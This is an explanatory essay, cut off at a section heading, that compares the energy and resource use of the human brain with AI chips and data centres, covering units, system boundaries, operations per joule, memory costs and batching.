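# Can machine intelligence match the resource use of the human brain?

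## What is being compared, and in what units

People have compared brains with computers for about as long as electronic computers have existed. They compare the energy, materials and industry behind human thought with those behind machines that do some of the same work. The comparison matters more now that large language models (LLMs, programs that learn to write by predicting text) are widely used, because people draw conclusions from it about whether artificial intelligence (AI) is wasteful, limited or even possible.

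Comparisons usually start with power. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, which Riaz likened to the wattage of a light bulb in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (September 2026). Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, draw megawatts, or millions of watts. In October 2026, the neurologist Wang also contrasted the brain's "mere 20 W" with the "enormous computing resources and energy" of AI in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*

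Both figures are sound. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the brain's metabolic needs at about 400 kilocalories a day, which is 19 watts. But dividing one figure by the other compares a machine that serves a great many people with an organ that serves one. The world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to Space Daily's *The energy debate around AI keeps anchoring on the watt-hours* (2026). That is an average of 47 gigawatts, or just under 6 watts for each person alive, and it includes video, email and banking as well as AI. Those people's brains drew roughly 160 gigawatts. The familiar contrast therefore depends heavily on the choice of denominator, though this doesn't make the machines efficient, since they did only a small part of the world's thinking.

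Many versions of the contrast also set a running brain against the training of a model. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) puts the brain's 20 watts beside the megawatts that the largest models draw during training. The 2023 paper *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* puts the same 20 watts beside the 1,000 megawatt-hours and more that went into training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. One of those numbers is a rate and the other a total, so they have no ratio at all. Converting the units helps a little: a brain would need about 5,700 years to use 1,000 megawatt-hours. Even so, the training happens once and any number of copies of the model can then run, while the brain's 20 watts pay for thinking, learning and staying alive all together. (The retort by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, which Afifi-Sabet (2026),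 in *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*, relays, that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", at least puts training beside training.)

Estimates for the machine alone go wrong in similar ways. In *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, Adolf (2026) criticises writers who compare a whole data-centre campus with a country without saying how much of the campus is running, and others who measure one query on a half-idle server and multiply by a billion users.

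### The terms

Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts, and energy is the total used, measured in joules or watt-hours. One watt is one joule per second, and one watt-hour is 3,600 joules. A 20-watt brain uses 480 watt-hours a day, about half a kilowatt-hour.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers in a computer, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these done per second. The nearest equivalent in the brain is the synaptic operation, the effect of one nerve impulse crossing one synapse (a junction between nerve cells). Engineers often treat one synaptic operation as equal to one or a few FLOP, and much of the comparison between brains and computers depends on this convention.

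Training sets a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the energy used in the final training runs of Olmo 3, a family of openly published language models, at about 1.95 million kilowatt-hours. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues measured inference in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) and found that the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's assistant, used 0.24 watt-hours.

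Inference is cheap partly because of batching, which means serving many requests at once. To produce each piece of text, a chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it can fetch them once for a whole batch. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, models the energy per token (a word or part of a word) as

E(b) ≈ (mb + k) / b = m + k/b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the fixed amount of resources used to move the parameters, and m is the amount that each request adds. Each request's share of k is k/b, so in a batch of a hundred it is a hundredth of k. Larger batches make users wait longer between tokens. A brain has no equivalent of batching, since it can't think for a hundred people at once, but it doesn't need one to be efficient.

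The embodied footprint of a device is the energy and materials used and the emissions released in making it, rather than in running it. It includes, for example, the fuel a factory burns to produce a chip. Life-cycle assessment is the standard method for adding up these quantities from mining to disposal.

The remaining two terms, system boundary and unit of output, cause most of the confusion. The system boundary determines which resource use is counted. In 1990 the engineer Mead estimated that a whole computer used about 100 times as much energy per operation as the chip inside it, so counting only the chip could make a machine look 100 times more efficient. The unit of output is what resource use is measured per, such as an operation, a word or a working program. Olin-Ammentorp measures energy per word. People converse at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules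 per spoken word.

A poor choice of unit can reverse a result. A 2019 opinion piece, Mind Matters' *The Brain Exceeds the Most Powerful Computers in Efficiency*, puts a human Go player at 50 operations a second, on the grounds that conscious thought handles about 50 bits a second, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, at 10 trillion. By that count the machine does 200 billion times as many operations as the person and looks very wasteful. But a footnote in the same piece says the brain might manage a petaflop (10¹⁵ FLOP) per second, and by that count the person does 100 times as many operations as the machine. Neither figure for the brain is absurd, but the first comparison counts every step inside the chip while leaving out nearly everything the brain does to produce a conscious thought.

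At the other extreme, *Natural Intelligence* (2025) counts the chemical steps by which living cells process information. By that measure, one person processes more information than all the world's data centres combined. Most of those steps keep cells alive and have nothing to do with reasoning, so the result is of little use for estimating the resources needed to produce a paragraph or a proof.

### Three boundaries on each side

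For a person, the narrowest boundary is the brain, which uses about 20 watts. The next is the whole body, which the brain needs to function. In typical cases from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Energy Requirements of Adults*, a sedentary 55-kilogram woman needs 8.26 megajoules a day, or 96 watts, and a moderately active man needs 12.42 megajoules, or 144 watts.

The widest boundary includes food production, housing, schooling and everything else that supports a person, and the figures for it are rough. The US Energy Information Administration's *How much energy does a person use in a year?* (2024) divides each country's primary energy use (fuel and other sources before conversion) by its population. The world average for 2022 comes to about 2.5 kilowatts per person, and the American figure for 2023 to about 9.3 kilowatts. American homes account for about 2 kilowatts of that.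 The total also covers flights, factories and the data centres themselves, so it is an upper bound on the energy needed to support a thinking person. Primary energy is also not directly comparable with a data centre's electricity use, because power stations lose much of their fuel's energy as heat.

For a machine, the matching boundaries are the chip, the data centre, and the data centre plus manufacture. Active AI chips account for about 0.14 of the 0.24 watt-hours that Elsworth and colleagues measured for a prompt. The rest goes to ordinary processors and memory, idle machines kept ready for extra traffic, and cooling and power conversion. A narrower method, common in earlier studies, counts little besides busy chips and gives 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt. The 0.24 figure excludes training, the outside network and the user's device. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* finds a slightly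 larger gap between chip and building for Olmo 3. Its calculation multiplies the chips' energy by 1.74 to include the rest of the computing equipment and by 1.2 to include the building, so the data centre uses about 2.1 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt-hour used by the chips.

| Boundary | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Innermost | Brain: about 20 W | Chips: about 0.14 Wh per prompt |
| Middle | Body: 96 to 144 W, or 5 to 7 times the brain | Data centre: 0.24 Wh per prompt, or 1.7 times the chips |
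| Outermost | Body plus food, housing and schooling: up to 2,500 W (world) or 9,300 W (US), or 125 to 470 times the brain | Data centre plus manufacture: mostly given as emissions and water |

The person's figure grows far more than the machine's as the boundary widens. The choice of boundaries can therefore favour one side before anything is measured. Comparing a brain with a data centre favours the person, while comparing an American's whole energy use with a chip favours the machine.

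Manufacturing is hard to include in an energy comparison because the published figures are often in other units. Elsworth and colleagues count the making of AI chips in their emissions per prompt but not in their watt-hours. They also cite a life-cycle assessment by the French company Mistral, which gives 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a reply of 400 tokens. Google's figure for water is 0.26 millilitres per prompt, about 170 times less. The models, the replies and what each figure counts all differ, so nobody can tell from the two numbers alone which service uses water more efficiently. Energy figures have the same problem, and two sets of measurements of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters differ by a factor of six.

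People also disagree about how much of a person's energy use to count. A brain draws nearly the same power whether or not its owner is working, and the owner would eat and sleep anyway, so one could argue that an hour of thought uses almost no extra energy. Olin-Ammentorp argues that the energy used for seeing, hearing and regulating the body is not "optional" and belongs in the total, because a brain can't speak without doing these things too. Google's engineers count idle machines for the same reason, since the service can't work without them. Counting only the extra energy and counting the total are both defensible, provided the same rule is applied to the person and the machine.

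Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) illustrate the general point with an extreme case in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*. They too begin with the 20-watt brain, then show that a machine could in theory copy any amount of information into blank memory while giving off almost no heat, provided that the memory was blanked outside the boundary of the system being measured. The apparent saving disappears once the boundary includes the blanking. They conclude that comparisons are meaningful only under explicit conventions about what lies inside the boundary.

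### A short history

In *The Computer and the Brain*, published posthumously in 1958, the mathematician John von Neumann put the brain at about 10 watts and 10 billion neurons (nerve cells), or a billionth of a watt per neuron. A vacuum tube, then a standard switching part, drew 5 to 10 watts, and a transistor perhaps a tenth of a watt. Per part, the brain used less power by a factor of 10⁸ to 10⁹. But the artificial parts were also 10⁴ to 10⁵ times faster, so von Neumann divided the first factor by the second and concluded that the brain performed about 10⁴ times as many actions per second at equal power. Many later comparisons omit this correction for throughput. Von Neumann also warned that many slow parts can't always replace a few fast ones, or the reverse, because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

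Carver Mead, in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), counted synapses instead of neurons. He estimated that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving some ten impulses a second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations a second on a few watts, or around 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. A microprocessor of the day used about 10⁻⁷ joules per operation, making the brain a billion times more efficient. Mead thought the brain was also 10 million times more efficient than the best digital technology he could imagine, which would need 10 megawatts to match it. He attributed the gap to digital design rather than the transistor itself, estimating that digital chips lost a factor of 100 in charging wires and another 10,000 in switching thousands of transistors for a single operation. He proposed using the physics of the transistor to do the arithmetic directly, as he believed nerve membranes do, and named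 such machines neuromorphic.

Von Neumann's figures imply that one action of a neuron uses about 10⁻¹¹ joules, 100,000 times the energy Mead gives for one operation. Most of the difference comes from counting operations instead of neuron actions.

By 2006 the contrast had become popular lore. Zimmer (2006), in *You’re a Dim Bulb*, found it in a press release about the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen, who estimated that the brain uses 10 watts and that a computer of equal processing power would use a gigawatt. Meanwhile the field had not taken the direction Mead urged. In his review *Neuromorphic Engineering*, Mead (2022) recalls that the first issue of *Neural Computation*, in 1989, carried work on both neural networks in software and low-power chips modelled on the senses. Software networks became dominant once general-purpose hardware was fast enough. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition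 network trained on graphics cards made for games, won a major contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The brain-like chips have only recently reached the market.

For most of this period, nobody could compare finished work because machines couldn't do the tasks in question. Olin-Ammentorp notes that the brain's advantage seemed self-evident while computers still failed at ordinary language and vision. Now that LLMs can write prose and code, we can compare the resources that people and machines use to produce the same page. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that LLMs on current chips, with batching, use less energy per word than a speaking brain, though he adds that they need a lot of resources for memory and learning.

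### What people conclude

Some people conclude that advanced AI is infeasible because a machine that matched the brain would need more power than anyone could supply. Others conclude that AI has little room to improve, drawing on arguments such as Jacob Cannell's in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain already works close to physical limits. Wang accepts much the same premise but infers that chips can still improve a lot. Still others conclude that AI will remain dependent on human industry, since its chips, mines and power plants need people to run them, whereas a human population maintains itself. Some think AI isn't worth building because of the resources it consumes, while others think it is, because it will do the same work with fewer resources than a person needs.

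## The energy cost of one operation in a brain and in a chip

Most of these conclusions depend on an estimate of the energy used by a single operation, either a synaptic operation in a brain or a FLOP in a chip. Recent estimates for both fall between 0.03 and 0.7 picojoules (pJ, 10⁻¹² joules), so the billionfold gap that Mead described in 1990 has mostly closed for single operations. A wide gap remains in memory, and chips come near the brain's efficiency only when many users share them.

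### How the brain uses its energy

The brain's fuel is glucose, a sugar that the blood must deliver continuously because the brain stores very little. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) explains that cells break down each glucose molecule with oxygen and use the energy to make 30 to 32 molecules of adenosine triphosphate (ATP). ATP powers most of what the cell does.

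Much of the ATP powers pumps, which are proteins in a neuron's outer membrane that push sodium ions out of the cell and pull potassium ions in. This leaves a voltage across the membrane. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes what happens when the neuron fires. Once the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and ions rush in. The resulting spike in voltage is the nerve impulse, and it travels down the axon, the neuron's output fibre. At the end of the axon it lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters into the narrow gap before the next neuron. These open channels in the next neuron, and its voltage rises or falls a little. The ions flow in without using ATP, but the pumps use it afterwards to move them back.

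In grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and most synapses, Jamadar and colleagues attribute about 70% of energy use to signalling: 49% to transmission across synapses, 9% to nerve impulses, 8% to calcium activity on the sending side of the synapse and 4% to recycling neurotransmitters. Maintaining the resting voltage takes another 20%, and general upkeep of the cell takes 11%. In white matter, which consists mainly of long-distance fibres, signalling takes only 18%.

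These shares come from models as well as recordings, and they vary a good deal. The same review cites rodent figures of 47% of grey matter's energy for impulses and 34% for the effects of neurotransmitters on the receiving neuron. For the whole human brain, *The restless brain* gives a figure of 60 to 80% for signalling, but advises caution about the basis of that estimate. The division between signalling and upkeep also depends partly on definition, because the same pumps do both jobs.

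Jamadar and colleagues conclude that goal-directed mental work raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%, or roughly 1 watt. Researchers can't easily measure ATP in a living human brain, so the estimate relies on scans of glucose uptake and blood flow. *The Role of Motivation, Glucose and Self-Control in the Antisaccade Task* cites estimates from 0.5% to 12%. Even at 12%, most of the brain's energy use would not depend on what the person is trying to do.

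The estimates below use the brain's full 20 watts rather than 1 watt, because a resting brain is still consolidating memories, regulating the body and producing stray thoughts about plans and past events.

Energy also seems to limit how often neurons fire. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, a neuron could in theory fire 500 times a second and would carry the most information at 250, but the average is about 4. An impulse that reaches a synapse triggers neurotransmitter release only about 20% of the time. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey's explanation is that evolution maximised information per molecule of ATP, which is highest when a neuron fires fewer than 10 times a second.

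### Computation and communication in the cortex

William Levy and Victoria Calvert tried to separate the energy the brain uses to compute from the energy it uses to send the results elsewhere. Computation here means, roughly, a neuron's work in combining its inputs. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), they estimated that long-distance communication in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, took more than 20 times as much energy as computation. In a later version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, they put computation at 0.1 watts and communication at 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much.

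Both numbers measure the power supplied by ATP, whereas the usual 20 watts measures the power supplied by glucose. The difference between 3.6 and 20 watts includes heat lost in making the ATP, upkeep, and energy used outside the cortex.

The computation figure halved between the two versions, which suggests how sensitive it is to assumptions. It also depends on a division of the budget that, by the paper's own account, differs from earlier work. Counting all synaptic transmission as computation would give a far smaller ratio, since transmission accounts for about half of grey matter's energy in the budget above. The factor of 35 is therefore less reliable than the broader conclusion that moving signals takes a large part of the brain's energy. Moving signals also takes a large part of a chip's energy, which engineers can measure more directly.

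### Turning the brain's work into operations per second

Comparing the brain with a chip requires knowing how many operations the brain does, which nobody can measure directly. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain.

The *mechanistic method* estimates how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The simplest version multiplies the number of impulses that cross synapses each second by the FLOP needed to model each crossing. For example, if there are 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ crossings a second and each takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model, a computer would need between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

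The *functional method* starts with a part of the brain whose function artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives it less weight, partly because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does, and partly because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain. The *limit method* divides the brain's energy budget by the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release, to get an upper bound. The *communication method*, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, uses communication within the brain as evidence of its computing capacity. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* had earlier used a similar method to estimate that the brain performs 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ "traversed edges" a second, a measure of how fast a computer can follow links through a network.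 Sequoia, the best supercomputer on that test at the time, reached 2.3 × 10¹³, so the brain was between about as fast and about 30 times as fast.

Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%. These probabilities are his own judgments, based on calculations he describes as back-of-the-envelope.

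None of the four methods gives the minimum amount of computing that intelligence requires. Modelling the brain's parts shows at most that a certain amount of computing would be enough to do things the brain's way. A different algorithm might do the same tasks with much less, as a pocket calculator does with long division. The functional method has the same limitation, because today's artificial vision systems may also use more computing than they need. The limit method bounds how much computing the brain could be doing, but doesn't show how much of that its tasks need.

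The experts disagree largely because they place the burden of proof differently. Some start with a simple model of the neuron and ask for evidence that it omits something important, while others start with the full biochemistry and ask for evidence that it is safe to simplify. Experiments haven't settled the matter even for very small animals. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

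### How a chip uses its energy

The smallest event in a chip is the switching of a transistor. To switch it, the circuit has to charge a tiny electrode called the gate, which takes an energy of about

E = CV²

where C is the gate's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, calculate a capacitance of 64 attofarads for a state-of-the-art transistor. At about 0.7 volts that comes to 31 attojoules, or 0.00003 pJ, and they give a range of 30 to 50 attojoules once they allow for stray capacitance.

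The basic step of a neural network is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which takes thousands of these switches and the wires between them. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that this step uses 0.1 to 5 pJ in logic alone. Shorter numbers take less energy because they need fewer transistors, which is why AI chips have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and now 4 bits.

The chip also has to fetch the numbers. An NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has 34 megabytes of memory in registers beside the arithmetic units and 50 megabytes in a cache slightly further away. Its main memory holds 80 gigabytes but sits in separate stacks next to the processor. A large model fits only in the main memory, so its parameters have to move from there to the arithmetic units repeatedly.

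Fetching data from memory outside the chip uses far more energy than doing arithmetic on it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (pJ) for fetching 64 bits and a few picojoules for an operation on them, a ratio of about 1,000. Those figures are for an older generation of manufacturing. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites newer figures from Bill Dally and colleagues, in which adding two 32-bit numbers takes 0.02 pJ and fetching them takes 1,300 pJ, about 64,000 times as much. The second ratio is so large partly because addition takes especially little energy, and partly because arithmetic has improved faster than memory.

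Designers reduce the energy per operation by using each number many times once the chip has fetched it. This is easy while an LLM reads a prompt, because the chip can process all the tokens together with the same parameters. It is harder while the LLM writes a reply, because each token depends on the ones before it. For a single user, the chip has to read every parameter from memory, use it for one multiplication and one addition, and then read it again for the next token.

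An H200, which has the H100's processor but more memory, makes a convenient example. Its 141 gigabytes can just hold the 140 gigabytes of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each. According to Patel and Singh, the chip can read 4.8 terabytes a second, so reading the whole model takes 29 milliseconds. Producing a token takes about 140 billion FLOP, which the chip could do in 0.14 milliseconds at its peak rate of 990 trillion FLOP/s. For one user, then, the arithmetic units would do nothing for more than 99% of the time. If the chip drew its full 700 watts throughout, it would manage about 7 billion FLOP per joule instead of the 1.4 trillion implied by its specifications. (In practice it would draw less, because idle units use less power.)

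With about 200 users in a batch, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the parameters, and the chip would come much closer to its specified efficiency. But for every token, the chip also rereads a stored record of the conversation, called the key-value cache, which is separate for each user. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, Patel and Singh calculate that the cache of a single conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up 43 gigabytes, nearly a third as much as the model. In the formula from the previous section, E(b) ≈ m + k/b, users share the energy of reading the parameters, which is part of k. The energy of reading each user's cache is part of m, which batching doesn't reduce, so batching saves less energy when conversations are long.

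Chips fall short of their peak rates for other reasons too. Patel and Singh report that an optimised program for attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others, used about 35% of the H100's capacity, compared with 80 to 90% for a well-tuned matrix multiplication. AMD marketed its MI300X at 1,307 trillion FLOP/s, but the chip reached about 620 trillion in independent tests, mostly because its software was immature. Mamaluy and colleagues also multiply the total by 1.1 to 1.5 to account for cooling, power conversion and idle equipment.

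They also give 10 to 100 pJ per operation for AI chips at the level of the whole system. That range seems too high for current AI work. It fits the supercomputer El Capitan, which uses about 17 pJ per operation for 64-bit scientific arithmetic, but the best AI chips use well under 1 pJ per operation at their peak rates.

### Operations per joule

Olin-Ammentorp makes the most direct comparison. He takes an average of 0.7 impulses a second per neuron, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and 20 watts:

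0.7 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 20 = 3.5 × 10¹² synaptic operations per joule

0.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 20 = 3.5 × 10¹³ synaptic operations per joule

The brain thus does between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, or 0.03 to 0.3 pJ per operation. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with a survey of 170 AI accelerators, which are chips built for neural networks. Most did fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or exceeded that figure. He expected the gap to narrow further over the next decade and perhaps close.

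At peak rates, the newest chips have already reached the middle of the range. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its 2026 Rubin chips lists 2 × 10²¹ operations a second with 4-bit numbers, or 20 trillion operations per joule. The table compares this figure with those of other chips, using the power ratings and peak rates from Patel and Singh.

| System | What is counted | Trillion operations per joule |
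|---|---|---|
| Brain, after Olin-Ammentorp | Synaptic operations | 3.5 to 35 |
| NVIDIA H100 (2022), chip only | 16-bit, peak | 1.4 |
| NVIDIA B200, chip only | 16-bit, peak | 2.3 |
| Google Ironwood (2025), chip only | 16-bit, peak | 3.8 |
| Google Ironwood (2025), chip only | 8-bit, peak | 7.7 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026), whole site | 16-bit, peak | 1.6 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026), whole site | 8-bit, peak | 7 |
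| NVIDIA Rubin (2026), whole site | 4-bit, peak | 20 |

Synapses aren't very precise, so it is fair to compare them with low-precision numbers in the machine. Olin-Ammentorp uses an estimate that the strength of a synapse carries about 4.7 bits of information, so a reasonable match lies between the 4-bit and 8-bit rows.

Other choices in the table favour the chips. Manufacturers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, but the two together do about as much as one synaptic operation. Counting them as one would halve every chip figure. The 4-bit figure for Rubin may also assume that the chip can skip some of the zeros in its calculations, since Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, lists it that way. Patel and Singh note that such "sparse" figures are about twice the ordinary ones. All the rates are also peak rates. Sharma allows for data movement,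 cooling and idle time, and takes 1 trillion FLOP per joule as a realistic sustained figure for 2026, a twentieth of Rubin's 4-bit peak. At that rate, the brain is 3.5 to 35 times more efficient per operation, or 7 to 70 times if a multiplication and an addition count as one.

The estimate for the brain is just as open to dispute. Quanta Magazine's average of 4 impulses a second would raise it nearly sixfold. But if only 20% of impulses trigger a release, each synapse transmits about 0.8 times a second, which is close to the rate Olin-Ammentorp assumes. His range is therefore fairly plausible if an operation means a successful transmission.

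Separate evidence supports it. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the energy use of the cortex by the density of its synapses. For primates, this gives 5,000 to 9,000 glucose molecules per synapse per second, enough to make 160,000 to 280,000 molecules of ATP. Burning one glucose molecule releases about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, so at 0.7 impulses a second the brain would do 17 to 30 trillion synaptic operations per joule, in the upper half of Olin-Ammentorp's range.

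Sharma gets a much larger advantage for the brain by counting more of what happens in it. He uses estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The higher estimates include processing within a neuron's branches and slower chemical signals. At 20 watts, that is 50 to 5,000 trillion operations per joule. Both calculations use the same power measurement, so the gap comes entirely from what each author counts as an operation.

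Counting only the 0.1 watts that Levy and Calvert attribute to computation, instead of the brain's full 20 watts, would make the brain look 200 times more efficient. A fair comparison would then count only the chip's arithmetic units, without their memory, and by Dally's figure those units can do 50 trillion additions per joule.

Much of the change since 1990 has come from the machines. The chips in the table use at least 100,000 times less energy per operation than the microprocessors Mead described, though part of the improvement comes from using shorter numbers. Replacing Mead's ten impulses a second and few watts with 0.7 impulses a second and 20 watts also raises the estimated energy per synaptic operation in the brain by a factor of several hundred. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI energy use* that the energy efficiency of AI hardware is still improving by about 40% a year,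 which doubles it every two years.

### Memory, and what batching hides

The brain's clearest advantage is its memory, which operations per joule don't measure. A synapse stores its strength in the same place where it acts on the signal, so the brain doesn't have to fetch its parameters. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that the brain stores 59 to 590 terabytes, at 4.7 bits for each of its 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. That is 200 to 2,000 times as much as the largest memory in his survey, which held 288 gigabytes. Nvidia's new Rubin chip also has 288 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*.

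People who simulate brains have run into this limit. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synaptic weights of his simulated brain. He didn't have that much storage, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell illustrates how the memory shortage affects energy use. A single GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip NVIDIA sells for AI) from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but it has less than a thousandth of the memory required. Holding the network therefore takes about 1,000 GPUs, which together have enough computing power to run about 1,000 copies of it at once. Running only one copy leaves nearly all of that power unused.

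The same calculation for NVIDIA's 2026 site gives a similar result. Its 12 petabytes of memory can hold about 200 different networks of 59 terabytes each. If the chips update each of a network's 10¹⁴ synapses 100 times a second, the pace Cannell uses in a related example, one copy needs 10¹⁶ operations a second. The site's 2 × 10²¹ operations a second are enough for 200,000 copies, or 1,000 of each stored network. Sharing the site's 100 megawatts among all the copies gives 500 watts each. If only one copy of each network ran, its share would be up to 500 kilowatts. With 10¹⁵ synapses per network, the site could hold only 20 networks, and both power figures would be ten times higher. These are best-case figures because they assume peak rates and ignore the working memory that each copy needs.

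Even the 500 watts is 25 times what a brain uses, although the chips and the brain do about the same number of operations per joule. The simulation needs more power because it updates every synapse 100 times a second, whether or not anything has happened there. A real synapse receives an impulse less than once a second and is otherwise idle. Software can skip some of the idle parts of a network, but ordinary accelerators work best on dense blocks of numbers. Chips modelled on the brain are designed to skip nearly all the idle parts.

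Cannell also estimates the energy needed to move the parameters when nothing is shared. Reading 10¹⁵ bits across the 3 centimetres between a GPU and its memory would take almost 3 kilojoules, or 300 kilowatts at 100 readings a second. A brain sends only its neurons' outputs over such distances, and these are about 10,000 times fewer than its connections. Several physicists and engineers rejected the theory of wires from which Cannell derived his energy cost. Their objections appear in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, whose organiser came to think the theory was probably invalid. But one critic noted that the wires in real processors typically use 10 to 100 femtojoules (0.01 to 0.1 pJ) per bit per millimetre for practical engineering reasons. Cannell's figure is at the top of that range, so his estimate is still within a factor of ten for existing hardware, even if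 it doesn't establish a physical limit.

Batching saves energy only when copies of a model share the same parameters. A thousand conversations with an LLM use a single set, whereas each person has a different set of synapses, changed by their own experience. If every copy of an LLM learned separately by changing its own parameters, the chip would have to store and fetch each set individually, and most of the saving would disappear.

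How much this matters depends on whether a capable machine needs as many parameters as the brain has synapses. The evidence so far suggests that many tasks don't require that many. Patel and Singh estimate that the largest current language models have around a trillion parameters or more, which is 100 to 1,000 times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. Those models fit on anywhere from a few chips to a few dozen, and they can already write prose and working programs.

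### Whether the two operations are comparable

Some critics think that all of these ratios are meaningless. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that giving a nervous system a speed in FLOP/s is "at least not trivial, or at worst a mismeasurement". A commenter on the prize announcement for Cannell's essay argues that FLOP/s and synaptic operations are "fundamentally incomparable". Anyone can test a machine rated at a million FLOP/s by giving it a million pairs of numbers every second and checking that its answers are correct. There is no such test for synaptic operations. They are events inside the brain, and their number alone doesn't determine what the brain can do.

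Applying the test for FLOP/s to a person instead gives an absurd result. The commenter supposes that someone would need a couple of minutes to multiply two long decimals, which is less than 0.008 FLOP/s. In that time, the person's brain would perform roughly 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ synaptic operations and use more than 2,000 joules, while a chip uses about a picojoule for the same multiplication. This doesn't show that brains are inefficient at thinking, because they are badly suited to multiplying decimals. Simulating every synapse may likewise be a task for which chips are badly suited.

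The objection is right that the ratio can't show how much energy a task takes. A chip that matched the brain's operations per joule might still need far more or far less energy to write a page, depending on how many operations its software used. Olin-Ammentorp calls it "undoubtedly reductive" to equate the chemistry of a synapse with a multiplication, and he offers the comparison as a supplement to his estimate of energy per word.

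But the energy figures don't depend on the equation. Dividing the whole brain's energy among its synaptic transmissions gives roughly 0.03 to 0.3 pJ for each, and a 4-bit operation on a Rubin chip uses about 0.05 pJ at the chip's peak. Engineers can use the brain figure to judge how little energy a physical system needs to store a weight and apply it to a signal, whatever else a synapse does. The figures for the energy used to move data are also physical measurements, as is the finding that chips lose most of their efficiency without batching.

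Carlsmith's estimates also remain usable, because he never assumes that the brain performs FLOP. He estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do the brain's tasks, which can be converted into power. At Sharma's 1 trillion FLOP per joule, a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would draw 1 kilowatt, about as much as a powerful desktop computer. The ends of Carlsmith's plausible range, 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, correspond to 10 watts and 100 kilowatts. These figures assume enough memory, enough shared work to keep the chips busy, and software that perhaps nobody knows how to write. Under those conditions, a single data centre could probably supply far more power than is needed to match one brain.

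## How close brains and chips are to physical limits

A chip that matches the brain's operations per joule may or may not be close to the best that physics allows. To find out, researchers compare brains and chips with the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit. Both use around ten million times that much energy or more per operation. Much of this gap may be impossible to close in a computer that also has to be fast and reliable, though people disagree about how much. They care about the answer mainly because Cannell and others have used it to predict how quickly AI could improve after it matches people.

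### The Landauer limit

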